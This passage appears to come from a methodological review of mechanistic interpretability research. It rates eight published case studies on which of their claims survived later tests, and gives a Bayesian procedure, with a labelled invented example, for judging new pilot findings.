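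## Which early practices went with survival

The eight cases described so far allow a rough comparison between what the first researchers did and how their claims fared.

In the first four columns of the table, "held" means later tests supported that part of the claim, "partly" means they supported a narrower or weaker version, "failed" means they contradicted that part or removed its main support, and "open" means nobody has tested it properly. Italics mark verdicts that rest mainly on the first team's own tests.

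The other columns show whether the first study tried inputs from a second distribution (such as another dataset or prompt format), repeated its measurements on random parts or networks, predicted the result of an intervention beforehand, and tested a rival explanation. They also show whether it reported what share of the effect its story explained, counted its failures, used several models or training runs, and worded its claim narrowly.

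| Case | Cause | Role | Scope | Uniqueness | New inputs | Random control | Predicted result | Rival tested | Share explained | Failures counted | Several models | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT neurons | Open | Failed | Failed | Failed | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder labels | Partly | Partly | Partly | Failed | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
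| Group multiplication | Held | Failed | Held | Failed | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Fact storage | Held | Failed | Partly | Failed | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Name circuit | Held | Partly | Partly | Failed | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Induction heads | Held | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
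| Copy suppression | *Held* | *Held* | *Held* | Open | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Rhyme planning | *Held* | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

The BERT row describes the pilot on one dataset, because Bolukbasi and colleagues overturned their own labels before they published. The copy suppression row looks best, but its verdicts come mostly from McDougall and colleagues, while outside teams have challenged the name circuit and group-multiplication accounts much harder.

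Survival varied most clearly with the part of the claim being tested. Claims about cause held in six of the eight cases and failed in none, while claims of uniqueness did not fully hold in any. A causal claim is easier to satisfy because a component can matter in many ways, whereas a claim of uniqueness rules out every other account. Barez and colleagues note that a computation identified by causal tracing may be sufficient for a behaviour or may be one of several mechanisms that jointly produce it, and that it is hard to tell which. The part of the claim being tested is therefore a better predictor of survival than any one practice of the team that proposed it.

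### Predictions, rivals and controls

Six of the first studies correctly predicted the result of an intervention, but two of those six stories were wrong about the role of the components they described. In the group-multiplication study, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activity of the relevant neurons with the exact matrix entries that their account predicted, and the network's loss fell by 70 per cent. However, a network that uses cosets also contains those matrix entries, so the replacement could have worked just as well if the account was wrong.

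A correct prediction is good evidence for a story only if a false story would probably have led to a wrong one. Stander and colleagues wrote that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data", and more than one theory turned out to be consistent with the results of their own interventions too.

The fact-storage study had a similar weakness. According to Hase and colleagues, a successful edit at the predicted place doesn't show whether edits work better where tracing effects are stronger, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether another place would be better. Meng and colleagues did compare places, but only on average.

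The name-circuit study made the riskier prediction that repeating the right name would cause more errors, and it did. A model that ignored repetition would not be expected to make these extra errors.

Testing a rival explanation is the most direct way to find a prediction of this kind, because researchers can look for an experiment where the two explanations predict different results. Only two stories, copy suppression and rhyme planning, had a first study that fully tested a rival, and neither was among the three that failed on role. However, researchers can only test rivals they have thought of.

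Random controls are harder to assess because only the sparse-autoencoder study fully used one. That study compared features with random directions in a trained network, but detecting the problem that emerged required a comparison with features of a random network.

There is better evidence that random controls expose mistakes when researchers run them. In BERT, when annotators agreed that a set of ten sentences had a pattern, the pattern covered on average 6.8 sentences for neurons, 6.9 for random directions, and 5.1 for randomly chosen sentences. A researcher who looked only at neurons would have had no reason to doubt the patterns.

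Different controls also test different claims. In one of the small models that Jacopin tested for rhyme planning, the intervention made the injected word about ten million times as likely. When he scrambled the network's weights, the increase was at most 99-fold, so the large effect depended on what the network had learned. Scrambling the weights did not test whether the position of the effect was specific to the chosen features. A second control used random features in the trained network, and their effect appeared at the same position.

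As a control on his own code, Jacopin also patched activations at a position where two prompts were identical, which should have changed nothing. This check revealed a defect in an earlier version of the code.

### New inputs, more models and better accounting

Testing on new inputs mainly guards against overstating how widely a finding applies. A second dataset was enough to overturn the BERT labels, and Nainani and colleagues showed the limits of the name circuit by adding a few words to its prompts. Both stories whose claimed scope held up had been tested on new inputs from the start.

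They can also show that a role is more general than it first seemed. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small was first labelled a "negative name mover" based on sentences about people giving things to each other. McDougall and colleagues also examined repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no names to move. Head 10.7 worked against continuing the repeated pattern more strongly than any other head in the model. It was suppressing copying in both settings, but its original label described only the first.

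But testing on new inputs did not prevent the role claims about group multiplication and fact storage from failing. Using several models did not reliably prevent this either, since two of the four first studies that fully did so still made role claims that failed. Repeating an ambiguous measurement leaves it ambiguous. The extra runs did correct one guess by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks would prefer lower-dimensional representations.

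Reporting the share explained did not separate the successes from the failures either. Five first studies reported it, and two of their stories failed on role. Two different accounts can explain the same 85 per cent. The figure is more useful when researchers break it down. In the copy suppression study, limiting which earlier tokens head 10.7 could respond to preserved 95.2 per cent of its direct effect. Limiting what it could write about those tokens preserved 81.1 per cent, and applying both limits preserved 76.9 per cent. Most of the unexplained effect therefore came from what the head writes, so further research could start there.

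Counting failures has a better record. Four first studies clearly did it, and none of their stories failed on role. Wang and colleagues mention in their abstract that their tests point to gaps in their understanding. The pattern may arise because a team that has seen its story fail somewhere words its claim more carefully. It may also be that careful teams do many things well, and counting failures is one of the more visible ones.

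Investigating failures can also improve a story. When Wu and colleagues examined why their accuracy proofs failed for about half of the group-multiplication networks, they found that the networks whose neurons did not measure along a common line also had a higher loss and larger weights. This suggests that training had settled on a worse solution in those networks. An average over all the networks would have hidden the difference.

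### Do narrow claims survive because they say less?

How broadly a story is worded seems to matter. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize the family of circuits and features that networks learn" on their task. Meng and colleagues described how the middle layers recall facts and added that "we propose that this picture is complete". Both stories failed on role, as did the BERT labels, which were also broad, while none of the four stories with at least partly narrow wording did.

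Narrow claims may survive only because they contain less to refute, and the cases give this explanation a good deal of support. The causal part of a claim, which is the least demanding, held up most often. The claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning held up better than the claim that they account for most of it.

However, how easily a claim can be refuted depends on more than its breadth. The copy suppression account is narrow in that it concerns only the direct effect of one head in one model, but broad in that it covers ordinary text and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It could easily have failed on most of those tokens. The rhyme study made a narrow but risky claim that an intervention works only at the newline, and this result did not recur in most of the open models. The broad claim that each group-multiplication neuron uses a single representation held up in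 networks that other teams trained.

A passed test is stronger evidence for a claim when the claim would have been unlikely to pass if false. Suppose a reader gives each of two claims a 50 per cent chance of being true. The first would pass its test 95 per cent of the time if true and 80 per cent if false, so a pass raises the reader's belief only to 54 per cent. The second would pass its test 80 per cent of the time if true and 10 per cent if false, so a pass raises the reader's belief to 89 per cent, even though the second test is more likely to fail a true claim.

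Vague wording can also protect a claim by letting its meaning shift. Joshi and colleagues point out that different papers use the same word, such as "mechanism" or "circuit", for different quantities. The dispute over whether models "plan" rhymes arose partly because people used "plan" in different senses. Researchers therefore deserve credit for narrow wording when it commits them to a component, a set of inputs and a result that a test could contradict, but little credit when it only removes the part of the claim that someone might have tested.

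### How easily luck could produce the pattern

Anyone who draws up such a table chooses the cases and practices already knowing which stories survived, so it is easy to find a practice that seems to explain the outcome.

Suppose that three of seven stories survive, and that each of nine practices is present in three of the seven at random. There are 35 ways to choose three stories from seven. The chance that at least one practice is present in exactly the three survivors is

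1 − (34/35)⁹ = 23 per cent

The pattern in the table is looser than this, so luck could produce it more easily. Three of the eight stories failed on role, and all three were among the four that lacked a narrow claim. Four stories drawn at random would include all three failures 7 per cent of the time (5 of 70 possible draws). With eight independent practices, each missing from four stories, at least one would show this pattern by chance 45 per cent of the time.

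The ratings also involve judgment. Meng and colleagues reported how often their edits failed on reworded prompts and how often they changed the answers for similar subjects. The table gives them only "partly" for counting failures because they did not count the facts for which tracing pointed to the wrong layer. If that rating were "yes", the table would include a story that counted its failures and still failed on role. A reader could also argue that the random-network results refute the role of sparse-autoencoder labels. That change alone would make narrow wording a perfect predictor, because the four stories without it would be the only four failures.

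The eight cases aren't independent either. Neel Nanda co-wrote the first studies of induction heads, group multiplication and copy suppression, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote those on the name circuit and copy suppression. The copy suppression study started from a puzzle the name-circuit study left open, so its authors could learn from the earlier work.

Finally, some stories were easier to refute than others. In group multiplication, researchers could test every input and knew the mathematics of the task exactly. A role claim about a large language model could be just as wrong and still be marked "partly" in the table, because nobody has found an experiment that shows it is wrong.

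The table therefore suggests hypotheses but doesn't prove any. The most promising is that testing rival explanations and counting failures help role claims survive, while testing on new inputs helps scope claims survive. To check this, researchers could rate a new set of papers on these practices and register the ratings before anyone retests the results, then see which claims hold up.

### Judging a new pilot

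A reader who meets a new pilot can apply the same reasoning without waiting for such a study:

1. Split the claim into cause, role, scope and uniqueness, and write each part as a sentence that could be false.
2. List the forks: how many behaviours, components, prompts, ablation methods and measures the researchers tried or could have tried.
3. For each part, name the cheapest test that could refute it, and set the pass mark before looking at the results.
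4. Estimate how often the claim would pass if it were true and if it were false, then update.

The last step uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if true / chance of the result if false)

If the result is equally likely either way, belief should not move at all, however impressive the result looks.

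In an invented example, researchers running a pilot report that head 7.3 in a small language model closes quotations by detecting an open quotation and raising the score of the closing mark. The evidence is eight hand-picked prompts on which zeroing the head's output lowers the average probability of the closing mark from 60 to 20 per cent.

The next step is to count the comparisons. The researcher looked at three behaviours, two ablation methods and two measures of success, which makes 12 analyses. Each covered the model's 144 heads, so this head stood out among 1,728 comparisons. The 40-point drop is probably an overestimate, and eight chosen prompts show little about ordinary text. But the effect is large and appeared on every prompt, so a reader might start by putting the probability that the head matters at 60 per cent. The other parts of the story are stronger claims and deserve lower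 starting probabilities.

The cheapest useful tests might be these:

- **Cause:** Draw 100 new passages at random, each ending where a quotation should close. Replace the head's output with its output on other passages, and require a drop of at least 10 points. Run the same test on 20 random heads. If two of them pass, 10 per cent is a rough estimate of how often a head with no special part in the behaviour would pass.
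- **Role:** Use passages in which an earlier quotation has already closed. A rival account is that the head repeats any punctuation mark it has seen. The rival predicts that the head will still raise the score of the quotation mark, whereas the story predicts that it won't.
- **Scope:** Draw 20 passages of ordinary web text that contain quotations, and require the predicted effect in at least 17. If the story really fits 90 per cent of such passages, it will pass 87 per cent of the time. If it fits only 70 per cent, it will pass 11 per cent of the time.
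- **Uniqueness:** Remove head 7.3 and search the other heads for one that can do the same job. A search can miss a substitute, so finding none is weak evidence that none exists.

The starting beliefs for role, scope and uniqueness apply only if the head has already passed the test of cause. If it fails that test, the other tests are hardly worth running.

| Part | Belief before the test | Chance of passing if true | Chance of passing if false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
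|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 60% | 90% | 10% | 93% | 14% |
| Role | 30% | 85% | 20% | 65% | 7% |
| Scope | 25% | 87% | 11% | 73% | 5% |
| Uniqueness | 10% | 90% | 40% | 20% | 2% |

Most of these inputs are judgements, so other values are worth trying. A sceptic who initially gave the causal claim a 30 per cent chance would reach 79 per cent after a pass. The gap between the sceptic and the first reader would shrink from 30 points to 14. If changing an input within reason reverses the conclusion, the test was too weak.

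Suppose the head passes the tests of cause and role, but shows the predicted effect in only 14 of the 20 web passages and has a substitute in a later layer. We could then be fairly confident that the head helps close quotations, and lean towards thinking that it detects open ones. But we would have no good reason to believe that it does this across ordinary text, or that it is the only head that can.

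The researcher may then notice that all six failures contain a quotation inside another quotation, and restrict the claim to simple quotations. The restricted claim could well be right, but the researcher designed it to fit the 14 remaining passages, so those passages can't test it. It is a new pilot finding that needs to be tested on 20 new passages.
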